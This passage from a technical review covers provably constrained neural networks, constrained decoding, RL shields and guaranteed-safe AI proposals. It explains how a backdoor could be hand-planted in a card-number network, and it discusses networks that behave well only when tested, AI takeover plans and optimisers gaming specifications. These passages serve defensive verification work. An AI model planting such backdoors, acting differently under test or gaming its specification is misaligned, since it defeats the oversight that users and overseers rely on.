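| HardNet | −14.10 | None | 6.69 ms |

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the limit on the number of constraints. Its layer tries every combination of constraints that could determine the corrected output, discards corrections that break any constraint, and keeps the one closest to the proposal. With 11 inequalities and five outputs, there are 1,023 combinations. On 1,000 problems with five outputs, three equations and five inequalities, the layer broke no constraint but took 1.3 seconds, versus about a thousandth of a second for a plain network. HardNet, used outside its conditions, broke nearly all the equations.

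Other layers approach a valid output in steps. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin et al., 2025) handles any convex set of permitted outputs, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. After a limited number of steps, the equations hold but the inequalities hold only approximately. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim et al., 2026) handles curved constraints by repeatedly replacing them with linear approximations. The violation provably shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, under assumptions about how smooth and well-behaved the constraints are. If the remaining violation is provably at most τ, enforcing an upper limit of b − τ keeps the output within the original limit b.

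An output can satisfy the constraint and still be useless for the task. Zhao and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated robot with the layer in place, and the robot got close to its goal without hitting any of three obstacles. When they added the layer to a controller trained without it, the robot got stuck beside an obstacle and never arrived. Presumably the controller kept steering into the obstacle and the layer kept canceling the movement.

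### Monotone and bounded networks

Some constraints can be built into the whole network instead of a final layer. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. If no weight is negative and every activation function is increasing, raising an input can never lower the output. Training can keep each weight from going negative by adjusting a number v and using v² as the weight. The designer has to know in advance which way the output should move with each input.

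With ReLU units, however, a network without negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It cannot compute min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with no positive weights can approximate any monotone function with four layers. These networks can compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Both weights are −1, and the two sign reversals cancel, so the output never decreases as x increases.

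Monotone networks are also easy to verify. If every input lies in a known range, the output is largest when all inputs are at their maximum and smallest when all are at their minimum. Two runs therefore give the exact output range, whereas finding it for an ordinary network might take a long search.

Another design limits how sensitive a network is to its input. A network has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd. If a two-class network with K = 1 decides by the sign of its output, and that output is 0.6, then no change to the input smaller than 0.6 can alter the decision. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, certifying a decision this way takes only one run of the network.

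The constants of successive layers multiply, so designers often use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances and keep each layer's constant at 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to scale such networks to 1 to 2 billion weights, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it raised the share of images classified both correctly and with a stability certificate by up to 8%. The certificate guarantees that a label is stable but not that it is correct, since even a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

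This guarantee holds only if training preserves orthogonality. An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues use a special update rule and restore exact orthogonality after every pass through the data. Anyone who fine-tunes the network with a standard method has to recalculate the Lipschitz constant.

### Rules between labels

A classifier that labels an animal as a trout should also label it as a fish. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains how a layer called CCN+ enforces such rules. The user sets the order of the labels, and the layer goes through them in that order, adjusting any score that breaks a rule given the labels already settled.

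Deciding labels one at a time works only if early choices never make later ones impossible. Suppose the rules are that every trout is a fish and no fish is a mammal, and the layer decides "trout", then "mammal", then "fish". If it accepted the first two, neither answer for "fish" would satisfy both rules. Before the network runs, a compilation step therefore adds the implied rule that no trout is a mammal.

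Konathala and colleagues extend this to labels with more than two values. Their layer selects the permitted value with the highest score and adjusts the scores so that this value ranks highest overall. In their example, the network scores yellow at 0.3, red at 0.5 and blue at 0.2, but the rules allow only yellow. The layer averages the yellow and red scores, then puts yellow slightly ahead, at 0.405 against 0.395 for red.

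A constructed output layer makes every output satisfy the rules, but someone has to state those rules as exact logic over the labels. Speed has been the main obstacle. When Konathala and colleagues tested methods of finding paths across 30 × 30 game maps, earlier layers with a guarantee ran out of time, and faster approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. Their own layer always produced valid paths. On Sudoku, it got 66% of boards right, and the rest followed the rules but were wrong. The best fast method without a guarantee got 25% right.

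Deciding labels in a fixed order can cause mistakes. Suppose at most one of two labels may apply, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. A layer that starts with the first label accepts it and must then reject the second. If the labels were otherwise independent, the probability that only the first applies would be about 0.005, compared with 0.49 for only the second. Both outcomes satisfy the rule, so guaranteeing the rule does not ensure that the layer picks the more probable one.

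### Grammars for language models

In grammar-constrained decoding, software determines which tokens could still lead to valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero before a language model chooses each token. This usually happens outside the network, so the same weights run without that software don't guarantee valid text.

The user has to supply an exact format, such as a JSON schema that lists the required fields and their types. The software then has to translate this schema into a grammar, which can fail. In a test reported in *STAGE* (2026), a widely used tool translated only 798 of 851 schemas. Simple masking ensures only that the text so far can still be completed, so the output may end with an open bracket if the model reaches its length limit before the text is complete. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) presents a decoder that, with a moderate loss of speed, produced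 valid JSON every time on three models. No other decoder in the comparison did this.

Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 14 tasks in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. All outputs matched the schema when a grammar constrained decoding, compared with 79% to 100% without a grammar, depending on the model. One decoding tool slowed most models by less than 4%, and the other by 9% to 13%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured slowdowns by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on two models with 8 billion weights.

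The effect on accuracy varies much more, as these results show, together with two from *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026):

| Source | Model | Change in accuracy with a grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Chavan | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | From 77% to 93% or 99%, depending on the tool |
| *STAGE* | Qwen3, 4 billion | Down 4 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3, 8 billion | Down 1.2 points |
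| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Down 25.3 points |
| *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* | Hermes 4, 405 billion | From 92.5% to 35% |
| *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* | A weaker model | From 0% to 75% |

The tasks and definitions of accuracy differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. But a grammar helps when a model's answer is right and its format is wrong. In Chavan's tests, two models wrote prices as text instead of numbers, and the grammar eliminated this error.

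A grammar can do harm because masking has the same weakness as settling labels in order. Masking blocks a token only if no valid continuation exists, so a model can start on text with valid endings to which it assigns very low probability. Even when a grammar does no harm, it cannot supply missing content. When asked to search the web and send an email, the smallest model in Chavan's study requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model requested both but gave "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email.

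### Shields for agents

In reinforcement learning, a shield checks each action an agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Unlike model checking, whose result applies to one finished policy, a shield works with any policy, including one that is still learning.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes what shields can guarantee. A classical shield blocks every action that could reach a bad state by chance or make one unavoidable. If the agent starts in a safe state, it never enters a bad one, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe. These guarantees require a correct model of every part of the environment that matters for safety. The shield can also be too strict, because it blocks actions with even a tiny risk.

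Many shields therefore allow a small risk at each step, but these risks add up, so such shields don't guarantee any limit on the total. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot, in general, guarantee such a limit without blocking some policies that respect it. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, can either stop or crash in each, and must keep its total probability of crashing to at most 1/2. A policy that crashes only in the first room is acceptable, and so is one that crashes only in the second. A shield that blocks neither policy must allow a crash in either room. But the shield's decision depends only on the room the robot has actually entered, so it also allows a policy that crashes in both. Heck and colleagues built shields that do guarantee the limit, but these block some acceptable policies.

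Shielding doesn't have to slow learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielded agents in small grid worlds earned high rewards early in training with few safety violations. An unshielded agent also learned the task but kept breaking the safety rule.

The guarantee is weaker without a complete model. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the relevant probabilities from data, so its guarantee holds only with high confidence. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will be safe. This made training considerably safer in their tests, but the network's estimates can be wrong.

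### Rounding in the final layer

The proofs for projection layers assume exact arithmetic. Suppose three outputs must sum to at most 0 and the learned network outputs (5, 0, 0). The exact correction subtracts 5/3 from each. In float32, 5/3 rounds down and 5 − 5/3 rounds up, so the corrected outputs sum to about 0.00000024 instead of 0. The error grows with the size of the network's output. If the first number is 5,242,880 instead of 5, the corrected outputs sum to 0.25.

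In float32, the guarantee no longer holds for all learned weights, because some weights produce proposals so large that rounding error can break the constraint. Limiting the size of the proposal first makes it possible to bound the rounding error and tighten the constraint by that amount. A layer that selects from a list of permitted options avoids the problem because it can exclude all other options.

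Rounding can also invalidate certificates based on a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified certifier on three small image classifiers. With ordinary trained weights, false certificates appeared only for input changes of about a millionth or less. Murray then added a constant of a million or more to the units of the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect afterwards, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but at least 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates for test images became false. Murray's own certifier, which also bounds the rounding error, rejects all the certificates shown to be false and takes milliseconds per image.

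### What a layer can enforce

A layer can enforce only what it can calculate from its inputs. An obstacle constraint, for instance, uses the position reported by a sensor. If the sensor reports that an obstacle is five meters away when it is three meters away, the layer enforces the constraint for the wrong position.

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), a layer restricts a planner to a certified subset of 8,640 courses of action. The layer reliably excludes everything outside the subset, but a separate procedure decides which courses of action belong in it, and the layer does not correct that procedure's mistakes.

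An output layer can enforce the constraint "the output is valid JSON" because a program can check it from the text alone. Honesty is harder to enforce because it depends on what the model believes, and two models could write the same sentence when only one believes it. A layer that receives only the sentence has to treat both cases alike, so it can guarantee honesty only by restricting the models to outputs that are honest in either case, such as an empty reply.

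Giving the layer access to a model's internal activity would help only if someone could state exactly which activity amounts to believing a sentence. Without such a definition, the layer could require a good score from a learned lie detector, but it would guarantee only the score, and dishonest answers that fool the detector would still get through.

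## What such guarantees are worth as safety assurance

So far the guarantees have covered narrow rules, such as a checksum, a fuel reserve or valid JSON. Some AI safety researchers want proofs that a powerful AI system will not seriously harm people. Constructed networks are among the few neural networks with exact proofs, so they give some idea of what proofs can contribute to safety.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

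*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Dalrymple was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, which set up the Safeguarded AI program to develop the idea.

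They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss rare faults, and a system might recognize a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The AI in this framework can be an opaque trained model instead of a constructed network, provided the verifier approves each output before anyone acts on it.

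Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale. The verifier scale runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) through various kinds of testing to 9 (a sound bound on the probability of failure) and 10 (the same bound, with a proof short enough for people to read). The specification scale runs from 0 (no specification) through 3 (hand-written rules for limited properties) to 7 (everything people might want, in every context).

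The card-number certificate would score at least 9 for its verifier but only 3 for its specification. It needs no world model, because its specification concerns only inputs and outputs. Gross's check of the taxi networks has small versions of all three parts. Its world model covers the taxi's moves and fuel, its specification is a requirement in PCTL, and its verifier is a model checker.

A proof about effects in the world can fail if the world model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy will then meet its specification for n steps in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. They suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong,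 and deploying it for limited periods, after which it has to pass verification again or shut down.

### Learn, extract, prove

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes replacing the neural network with ordinary code. A network first learns a skill from data. Another AI then studies the trained weights and rewrites the skill as code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. Only the code goes into use, on hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof.

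They reason that neural networks have an advantage only during training. Gradient descent can improve a network in small steps, but a search through all possible Python programs has no gradient to follow. After training, a network is just one way to run a computation, and conventional code can be equally fast. They expect that powerful verified systems "will generally not be neural networks".

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy demonstration. A network learned to add, an automatic tool turned it into a Python program, and the verification language Dafny proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof concerns only the program, so it holds even if the tool didn't copy the network faithfully, and a copy that added incorrectly would have failed it. But the proof required a definition of correct addition, and someone who can write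 that definition has little need for a network to discover how to add.

Learning contributes more to a task such as translation, for which nobody can write a good program by hand or a full specification. Extraction also becomes much harder. Even Transformer Programs, which Friedman and colleagues designed for extraction, ran to more than 2,000 lines and were still often wrong when Lee and colleagues trained them to rank symbols by frequency.

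Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can make AI safe. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. This is true in principle, but a proof can be too long for anyone to produce. For example, running a trained network on all 10¹⁶ card numbers would prove it correct or find a mistake, but would take centuries. The lack of a known proof is therefore only weak evidence of a flaw.

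### Proofs and the physical world

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms that matter happen in the world. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified the design of a navigation computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain design errors in the computer but didn't cover the parachute or the Martian wind, and nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely.

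An adequate model may also be far out of reach. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers that refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even with a perfect model, the proof would depend on accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and a buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

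Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For human behavior, which nobody can predict precisely, the model can include everything a person might do, and the proof must show that the specification holds in every case. This keeps the proof sound but can make it useless. If the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a car may be provably safe only at walking pace.

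They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Writing the assumptions down is useful for that reason, but they may still be false.

Another of their replies concerns the most extreme scenarios, in which an AI carries out an elaborate plan to take control. They argue that if an AI can plan that reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. However, the AI's model has to be right only about the plan it chooses, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves.

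A stronger reply is that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Constructed networks show that this works, since their design is why their certificates take little computation. But engineers also need an exact requirement to prove. A synthesizer could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but "refuse every harmful sequence" is not yet an exact requirement. Software has the same problem. Engineers can prove that a program resists certain attacks, but to prove that it never damages anyone else's system, they would have to describe all those systems, including their undiscovered bugs.

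*Formal Verification is Overrated* favors using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Developers who gave up general-purpose AI for verified tools could not compete with those who kept using it. This objection is especially strong for constructed networks, because their certified tasks are much narrower than those of ordinary software.

### When to build a network at all

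If someone can specify a task exactly enough to construct a network for it, an ordinary program can usually do the task better. In the game experiments, Python programs beat written networks in every comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept this for a standalone rule, where they consider the program simpler.

The objection is strongest when the specification already contains a method for computing the answer, as it does for a checksum. In other tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Solving a Sudoku can require a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing it with the original clues. A learned solver could propose grids, and an exact checker could reject the wrong ones. The solver would then supply answers that the specification doesn't, and every grid that passed the check would be correct. But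 the checker can be an ordinary program, so this is a reason to combine learning with exact checks, not to build the checks out of weights.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues name three situations in which a certified network is still useful: a test bed with a known answer, a model that mixes learned and exact parts, and a fixed accelerator (a chip designed to run networks). Test beds provide assurance only indirectly, by helping researchers evaluate their tools. Mixed models benefit if the learned parts have to train through the exact part, but a proof about the exact part doesn't show that the learned parts use it correctly.

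The number format matters on accelerators because many of these chips use fewer bits than float32. In float16, the condition for exact arithmetic is that the absolute values of a unit's terms sum to at most 2,048 steps. The card-number network reaches 44,405, so its certificate would not apply in float16. The arithmetic circuit reaches 1,279 and the gene finder only 10, so the same argument should cover both. Anyone building a network for such a chip would do well to choose the number format before the weights.

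### Hidden behavior

A certificate of exact equality rules out hidden behavior on its whole domain, regardless of who set the weights or why. Suppose a saboteur wants the card-number network to accept one particular invalid number. They could give one of the network's spare hidden units a weight of 1 from each of the sixteen inputs that represent the chosen digits, and a bias of −15. The unit would output 1 for the chosen number and 0 for all others, and a large output weight would turn that 1 into acceptance.

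Testing the network on 20,000 random strings would have a two-in-a-trillion chance of revealing this backdoor. The certificate would always reveal it, because the checker would have to track how many digits match the chosen number as well as the running total. That gives at most 145 × 17 = 2,465 cases at the end, and in one of them the network accepts a string with the wrong remainder.

A certificate also protects against a network that behaves well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this behavior as especially hard to rule out by experiment, since the network would pass every test it recognized. The certificate covers both test inputs and real inputs, as long as they are in the domain.

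A certificate for a weaker property leaves more room for sabotage. For example, the tic-tac-toe player provably never loses, but another player with the same certificate could be built to pass up a win whenever a certain opening occurs. The certificate also doesn't show whether never losing was the right requirement. Constructed output layers have the same limit, since they enforce only the constraint their designer wrote.

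### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification used to require years of expert work. The operating system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years to verify. Language models are now doing much of this work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

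Software verification has changed in a similar way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs.

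The proofs cover 239 of the entry points used for fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish this. The guarantee relies on a world model, here a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and holds on a real machine only if that description is accurate.

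People can trust 180 million lines of proof without reading them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof. People still have to read the statement the proof establishes. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that statement is one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2.

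"The program does not crash" is also short, but it is a weak requirement for software. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. Each library would need its own specification of what it should do, and someone would have to write and check each one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. In one case they discuss, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic asked Claude to write a formal version of a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the proofs are about a model and a specification that Claude wrote itself. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but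 also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

Computing certificates was never the bottleneck for the networks in *Spec2Weights*, since none took much more than a minute. Making proofs easier to produce could help more with the software around constructed networks. Tracr and ALTA have no correctness proofs, and the proof for Cajal doesn't cover its compiler's code. These programs are far smaller than the 123 libraries combined, so proving them correct now looks feasible, although someone would first have to define exactly what each source language means.

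Trained networks would benefit less from easier proof-writing, partly because a short proof of their behavior may not exist.

### Errors in specifications

Some specification errors occur when people translate a requirement into a formal language. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, robustness around one image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the usual format for network verifiers. VNN-LIB also has no formal definition of what its statements mean, which makes errors hard to detect. If a collision-avoidance network expects distances in feet but the specification gives them in meters, a verifier can correctly prove a property for the wrong distances.

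Other requirements have no exact definition to translate. An image classifier should be right about every realistic picture, but nobody has defined "realistic picture" mathematically. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the most common substitute is a small region around each training image. A proof for those regions does not cover realistic pictures outside them.

The formal language may also be unable to express the requirement. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems. Its operators can express that something is always true, true in the next state, or eventually true within a single run of the system. A requirement that fewer than one run in a million end in a crash concerns all possible runs together, so it needs a probabilistic language such as PCTL.

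AI could help with specifications as well as proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it could propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. A search for disagreements would have exposed the mismatch between the tax network's rate schedule and the official tax table. The table groups most incomes into $50 bands and charges everyone in a band the tax on its midpoint. A single person with a taxable income of exactly $50,000 in 2024 therefore owes about $5.50 more under the table than under the schedule, nearly three times the certified error of $1.90. Anyone shown that case could then choose between the two rules.

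This method doesn't work if all the candidates share the same mistake. People may also still disagree about a word like "harm" after they have seen the case.

The consequences of an error in the specification also depend on how the system uses it. The tax network applies a fixed rule, so a wrong specification produces the same wrong bill every time, and someone can notice and correct it. A planner searches for actions that satisfy its specification, and a more capable planner is more likely to find one that the specification permits but the people who wrote it would have forbidden. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.
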